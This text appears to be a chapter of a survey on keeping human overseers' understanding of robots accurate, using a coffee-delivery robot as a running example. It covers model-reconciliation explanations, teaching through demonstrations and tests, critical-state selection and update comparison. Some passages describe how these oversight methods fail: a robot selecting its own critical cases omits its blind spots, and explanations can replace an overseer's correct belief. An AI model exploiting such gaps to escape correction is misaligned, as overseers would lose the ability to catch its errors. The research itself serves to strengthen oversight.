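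Zahedi and Sreedharan mention that designers could deliberately make a robot less certain of its model of the task. They compare this to the off-switch game, a 2017 analysis by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let them switch it off. For the coffee robot, the amount of uncertainty would matter a great deal, because the value of catching errors is proportional to the error rate the planner assumes. A robot with a wrong map may calculate that it almost never fails, so designers would do better to estimate the error rate from tests and records of past failures.

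## Ways to correct the person's model

When a test shows that the overseer's model of the coffee robot is out of date, someone has to decide what to tell them. Listing every difference between the overseer's model and the robot's own would correct all the errors, but the list could be long, and most of it might be unrelated to the trip that puzzled the overseer. A single well-chosen fact is quick to hear, but it may leave most of the errors in place.

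### Searching for the smallest explanation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, worked out how a robot can find the shortest explanation that justifies its plan. They write each model as a list of small facts about the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. An explanation E is a set of corrections that move the person's model toward the robot's. It is complete if it makes the robot's plan π the cheapest one in the corrected model:

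C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

Here M_H is the person's model, and M_H + E is the same model after the explanation E. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in a model M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model.

The search starts from the person's model. The software tries each correction on its own, finds the best plan in the corrected model, and checks whether the robot's plan is equally good. If no single correction is enough, it tries pairs, then larger sets, so the first set that works is also the smallest. To save time, it begins with corrections that affect the robot's plan or the plan the person expects.

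The researchers use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who doesn't know this sees Fetch pick up a block, tuck its arm and drive off, and thinks the tuck was unnecessary. The smallest explanation that would correct this mistake is that Fetch must tuck its arm before moving.

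A later discovery can undo this explanation. If the person learned that Fetch must also lower its torso before moving, but didn't know that tucking the arm does this, they would expect a separate step for lowering the torso, and the robot's plan would seem to have left it out. A slightly longer explanation avoids the problem by telling the person both that Fetch must lower its torso before moving and that tucking the arm lowers it. After that, no other fact from the robot's model can make the plan look wrong.

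Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property monotonic. The equation above must still hold after the person learns any further set of facts, F, from the robot's model:

C(π, M_H + E + F) = C*(M_H + E + F)

The software finds the shortest monotonic explanation by working backward from the robot's model. It searches for the largest set of differences between that model and the person's that could be left unexplained, in any combination, while the robot's plan stays optimal. The remaining differences form the explanation.

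Both searches can take a long time, because ten differences have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and each is a new planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, the search for the smallest explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, the smallest explanations contained only two or three facts, and the monotonic ones three to five.

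### What the smallest explanation leaves out

Suppose the coffee robot can reach the room by three routes. In its own model, the long route costs 12, the shortcut 6 and a route through the lobby 9. The lobby route would cost only 5 without the crowds there. The overseer believes that the passage is closed and that the robot can't open the lobby door, so they expect the long route. They are missing four facts:

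| Fact the overseer is missing | Smallest explanation | Monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is open | Included | Included |
| Crowds add 4 units to the lobby route | Left out | Included |
| The robot can open the lobby door | Left out | Left out |
| The robot can't detect glass doors | Left out | Left out |

The first fact is enough to justify today's trip, since the shortcut now costs 6 in the overseer's model and the long route costs 12. But three of the four differences remain. If a colleague later mentions that the robot can open the lobby door, the overseer will think the lobby route costs 5, and the shortcut will look like a mistake again. Hearing about the crowds would have prevented this.

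Neither explanation includes the glass doors, because none of the three routes passes one. Yet the doors may be what the overseer most needs to know about before someone sends the robot to the new wing. The search can give some corrections more weight than others, but the weights only affect which explanation it chooses among those that justify the plan. They don't lead it to add a fact that makes no difference to the plan.

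Several explanations may also tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that users value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. Length is also only a rough guide to effort, and Sreedharan and colleagues call it a first approximation of an explanation's complexity. For an overseer, it would make sense to break ties in favor of the fact that matters on the most other trips.

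The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model exactly and that the person can find the optimal plan as well as the robot can. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a later version for a robot that is unsure what the person believes. The robot looks for one explanation that works for every model the person might have. If the coffee robot didn't know whether its overseer had heard about the lobby door, it would mention the crowds just in case.

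Both versions cover only optimal plans. For systems that combine continuous quantities, such as battery charge, with separate steps, no algorithm can always determine which plan is optimal. Many real robots would therefore have to justify their plans as good enough rather than optimal.

### People followed the explanations, and their trust rose

A follow-up experiment suggests that people can use explanations of this kind. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 27 people to play the commander of a search-and-rescue robot, using a map that might be out of date. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best one or just a workable one. A right answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. They could also give up 5 points for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map.

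The people who asked for explanations usually judged the route correctly. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study.

That increase in trust is hard to interpret because the robot was never wrong. The researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route but included none, so participants never had to tell a sound explanation from a mistaken one. The study shows that people can follow a list of corrections, but not that the corrections help them catch a faulty plan. Trust would have risen just as much if the corrections didn't help.

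In another part of the study, people took the robot's role and explained routes to a teammate with a faulty map. The 12 people who could explain as they liked mostly passed on every difference between the maps. The researchers asked another 10 to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest explanation. People seem to give the smallest explanation because they have to be brief, rather than because they find it the most natural. Some of the 12 also added written comments. As a group, the 12 were surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

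Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot can sometimes say even less if it explains itself afterward. For example, someone who has seen it drive through a supposedly blocked corridor can work out that the corridor is clear. But this only works if the person was watching. If a trusted robot wrongly assumes that its overseer was, it would leave out facts the overseer had missed.

Explanations may also fail when trust is low, because skeptical people may hear them as excuses, as Zahedi warned in a thesis. Zahedi and Sreedharan leave open whether people care about the difference between a plan they expected from the start and one they accepted only after an explanation. Their planner treats the two as equal. If skeptical overseers discount explanations, it may be better to start with something they can check for themselves, such as whether the robot comes out at the far end of the passage.

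### When the robot has it wrong

The search for an explanation only moves the person's model toward the robot's. Suppose someone locked the passage last night, but the robot's model still shows it as open. The robot will explain that it is heading there because the passage is open. If an overseer who knew about the lock accepts this explanation, they replace a correct belief with the robot's mistaken one.

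Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let corrections go both ways. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When it doesn't offer to do something, the user can ask why in ordinary language, for example "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model then checks the robot's records in a fixed order:

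1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Is the action possible after all?
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is a requirement for the action missing, or did the robot never learn the action?

The robot explains the first mismatch it finds, and the user can disagree. If the robot has recorded the microwave as closed and the user says it is open, the software changes the record. If the robot hasn't located an object, the software runs a second check for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The robot doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs, because the user's question reveals the relevant ones.

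Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each one three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot hadn't located an object. Its accuracy was 78.8 percent on missing requirements and 78.1 percent on suggestions for how to recover. Some errors came from unusual names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on missing requirements to 92.4 percent.

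One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers. The figures measure how often the explanations were correct. The researchers haven't yet run a user study, so they haven't tested whether the explanations help people understand the robot better.

The approach suits the user of a robotic arm better than the overseer of a trusted robot, because a person who wants a cup notices at once if the arm won't grasp it, while an overseer whose coffee arrives has no reason to ask a question. Letting the user overwrite the robot's record is also risky. If the coffee robot's overseer insisted that the open passage was closed, the robot might delete a correct fact and go back to the long route. It would be safer to send the robot or a person to look at the passage before changing either model.

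An overseer can check a machine's explanations only if they reflect what the machine used to decide. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced language models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What each demonstration rules out

Some parts of a robot's model are easier to show than to describe, such as how it weighs a muddy path against a longer one. In the delivery example from Lee and colleagues, crossing a patch of mud is as bad as taking three steps. Suppose the person knows that the robot tries to avoid mud but doesn't know the penalty for crossing one patch, m steps.

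If the robot takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid a patch, the penalty m must be at least 2. If it crosses a patch where the detour would take four extra steps, m can be at most 4. Together, these two short examples narrow m to between 2 and 4.

Lee and colleagues express this as an inequality:

w · (μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0

The list w contains the value the robot gives to each feature, here −m for a patch of mud and −1 for a step. Each μ lists how often each feature occurs on a path. The first detour has one fewer patch of mud and two more steps than the path straight through, so the inequality becomes (−m)(−1) + (−1)(2) ≥ 0, or m ≥ 2.

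A person learns most from a demonstration that differs from what they expected. The software therefore samples beliefs the person might hold, works out the path they would expect under each one, and looks for examples that contradict those expectations. It adds only one new limit at a time so that the lesson doesn't become too hard.

To keep track of what the person believes, the software uses the weighted guesses described earlier, a technique known as a particle filter. After every demonstration or test answer, the software updates the weights:

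new weight = old weight × p(guess | evidence)

After the first detour, all guesses of m = 2 or more get the same value of p. Below 2, p falls off exponentially, so a guess of 1.9 loses a little weight and a guess of 0 loses much more. The low guesses are not ruled out completely, because the person may have missed the point of the demonstration. If a later answer suggests that they did, those guesses can regain their weight. If an answer conflicts strongly with nearly all the guesses, the software resets the filter, which could be useful when an overseer's understanding has changed a great deal since the last test.

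### Testing, then teaching again

After a few related demonstrations, the person takes a test in which they predict the robot's path in a new place. The test looks different from the examples and contains distracting details, so that copying an earlier path won't work. If the prediction is wrong, the person sees the correct path next to their own, followed by a simpler demonstration of the point they missed and another test. If they get that wrong too, they keep taking tests, with feedback but no more demonstrations, until they answer correctly.

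Lee and colleagues compared three versions of this method online, with 68 people in each group after exclusions. One group saw only demonstrations, another also took tests and got feedback, and the third went through the full loop. Everyone learned about two simulated robots, the delivery robot and one that could ride a skateboard, and then predicted each robot's path in six new places. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups.

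The researchers scored each prediction by its regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path earns than the robot's best path. If the robot would cross one patch of mud, which counts as 3 steps, and the person predicts a four-step detour, the regret is 4 − 3 = 1 step. A prediction that differs from the robot's path but is equally good has a regret of 0, so regret measures how well people understand the robot's priorities but can miss a failure to predict its exact route.

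Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with the full loop, a 43 percent reduction. Most of the difference came from the harder skateboard robot, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The group that had tests and feedback but no extra teaching scored 0.29, not significantly different from either of the other groups. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the extra teaching and how much from the tests.

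People in the full loop predicted better but didn't rate their own understanding any higher, which is another reason to test overseers instead of asking them how well they understand the robot. Owners of cars with cruise control showed the opposite pattern, with their confidence rising more than their knowledge. But tests can annoy people. With the skateboard robot, those who got tests without extra teaching found the lessons less usable than those who only watched demonstrations did, and several said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

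The method may not reveal a wrong goal, because it assumes that the person already knows which features could affect the robot's choices and only needs to learn how much weight each one gets. The researchers told participants the features in advance. Suppose the coffee robot's only goal is speed. A demonstration in which it drives through a meeting can show that it gives little or no weight to disturbing people, but the lessons will cover this only if disturbing people is on the list of features.

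### Practice with errors

Most teaching of this kind shows only the robot's correct behavior. Rithika Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (dated 2025, appeared online in August 2026), tested whether people also benefit from correcting wrong behavior. Mathematics teachers have had some success with this approach, and its benefits often show up only on a later test.

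All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations of two simulated robots, one of which was again a skateboard rider, and all got feedback on their practice tests. The tests took a different form in each group:

| Group | Task in each practice test | At first test | At second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Predict the robot's path | 14 | 12 |
| Self-explanation | Predict the path and explain the prediction | 13 | 8 |
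| Erroneous examples | Explain why a given path is wrong, then correct it and explain the correction | 12 | 10 |

Everyone took a prediction test right after the lessons, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers or regret on either test. From the first test to the second, the control group gave fewer correct answers on average, while the other two groups gave more. Narayan had hoped for this pattern, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret).

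The second test had 8 to 12 people per group, so it could have detected only a large effect. Narayan estimates that a future study would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. Even if the trend is real, the benefit might come from putting one's reasoning into words, because the self-explanation group had the largest drop in regret and never saw a wrong path. The delay was also only about a day, so the results are weak evidence about an overseer who has to remember a robot's behavior for months.

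Narayan took the wrong paths from the study by Lee and colleagues, choosing the mistakes people had made most often when predicting the robots, so these weren't robot faults either. Correcting them might clear up a common misunderstanding, but it wouldn't necessarily prepare anyone for a failed sensor or a bad update.

Practice with errors is still worth trying on overseers, because their job is to notice when something is wrong. Someone who has seen only optimal trips knows what some good behavior looks like but has to guess where errors begin. In the earlier signal detection example, unexplained good actions had an average surprise of 1 and errors an average of 2, and the overseer caught 26 percent of the errors they watched. If practice raised the average for errors to 3, the overseer would catch 64 percent, the same share as when the robot explained itself, with false alarms still at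 5 percent.

For the coffee robot, a practice session could include a trip through a meeting, a return to the long route after a fault deletes the shortcut, and a correct but unfamiliar trip through the lobby. The overseer would say which trips they would stop. Correct trips matter as much as errors because people who see only errors may learn to stop everything. Narayan's study measured how well people predicted correct behavior, so it doesn't show whether this kind of practice helps them detect faults.

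### Situations in which the choice matters

An overseer has limited time, so it makes sense to show them the moments that matter most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical situation as one in which the best action is much better than the average action:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Q(s, a) is the robot's estimate of how well things will go if it takes action a in situation s, and t is a threshold. In an empty corridor, the coffee robot might estimate 10 for keeping left, 10 for staying in the middle and 9 for keeping right. The best is only about 0.3 above the average, so the choice hardly matters. At the top of a staircase, it might estimate 10 for turning back and −50 for each of two ways of continuing, which puts the best action 40 above the average.

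The researchers trained two programs to steer a simulated car on a highway. The programs crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the slightly worse one failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw both programs. One group saw ten critical situations for each, another saw a one-minute drive, and a third saw randomly chosen situations.

People who had seen the critical situations were significantly more willing to take control from the worse program than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not make this distinction. This result is more useful to an overseer than the trust ratings, because it concerns when to step in. The first group also rated the better program as more trustworthy, but that difference wasn't significant.

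The method's weakness is that the robot selects which situations are critical. A robot that can't detect glass doors won't classify them as critical, so they won't appear among its examples. The overseer would have to notice that they are missing.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests this is difficult. Seventy-two people judged programs that played the video game Pong. Seeing a program make a wrong move in a critical situation sharply lowered their trust. When the examples left out an important situation, trust did not fall significantly, although people were somewhat more inclined to take control. Nearly half would have taken control in a critical situation even after seeing the program handle similar ones correctly.

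### Showing what has changed

After an update, an overseer who understood the old robot mostly needs to see where the new one behaves differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a way to find such differences. Their software runs one agent through a simulation and asks at every step what the other would do. When the two disagree, it lets each continue separately for a few steps, then scores the disagreement:

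importance = |V(end of first path) − V(end of second path)|

V is the combined value that the two agents give to a situation, rescaled so that both count equally. If the agents pass an obstacle on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance of their disagreement is 0. The software puts the most important disagreements into a short video that shows both agents at once.

Amitai and Amir tested whether seeing where two agents disagree helps people pick the better one. The study used 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. In all three pairings, people who watched the disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who watched a separate highlights video of each agent. Separate highlights can mislead people; several thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed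 its frog hopping back and forth between logs. The people who saw disagreements were no more confident in their choices than those who saw separate highlights.

The benefit was less consistent in a second experiment, in which 45 people judged how simulated drivers differed, for example in how much distance they kept. The disagreement videos were clearly better for only one of the two pairs of drivers, mostly because one driver's highlights happened to be misleading.

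Solomon and colleagues applied the same idea to updates. In their experiment, described earlier, people were much better at rejecting a harmful update when they saw the case where the two versions differed most. The researchers measured that difference by the score the user cared about instead of the agents' own values. This is safer because a robot with wrong values may also misjudge which of its changes are important.

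Comparing the old and new versions of a robot can't reveal a fault that both share. If neither version of the coffee robot can detect glass doors, both will behave the same way at the doors, and the video will leave those scenes out. The old version is also a good substitute for the overseer's beliefs only if the overseer understood it. For someone who never learned about the first shortcut, it would be better to compare the robot's plans with an estimate of what that person expects, such as one from a particle filter.

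### Training on what the robot can't do

A robot can't explain a weakness that its own model doesn't contain, but its makers may know about it from tests and accident reports and can tell the overseer directly. The 2020 simulator study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, described earlier, gives the clearest result for this kind of training. Drivers who received a detailed account of adaptive cruise control correctly answered about twice as many questions about its limitations as the other drivers, and they kept a greater distance when they switched it off at a hazard, though their greater experience may have helped.

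Telling people about limitations isn't always enough, since the drivers that Beggiato and colleagues studied tended to forget the ones they never encountered. Drivers seem to learn more from experiencing a problem than from being told about it, so training probably works better if it includes some problems.

For the coffee robot, the trainer could play a video of it approaching a glass door, pause the video, and ask the overseer what the robot will do next and whether to stop it. If the overseer answered wrongly, the trainer would explain why and show another example with a different door. The session could also include a wooden door, which the robot can detect, so that the overseer doesn't learn to stop it at every door. This would use the tests and feedback from the study by Lee and colleagues to teach a fact that neither the smallest explanation nor the robot's own list of critical situations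 would include.
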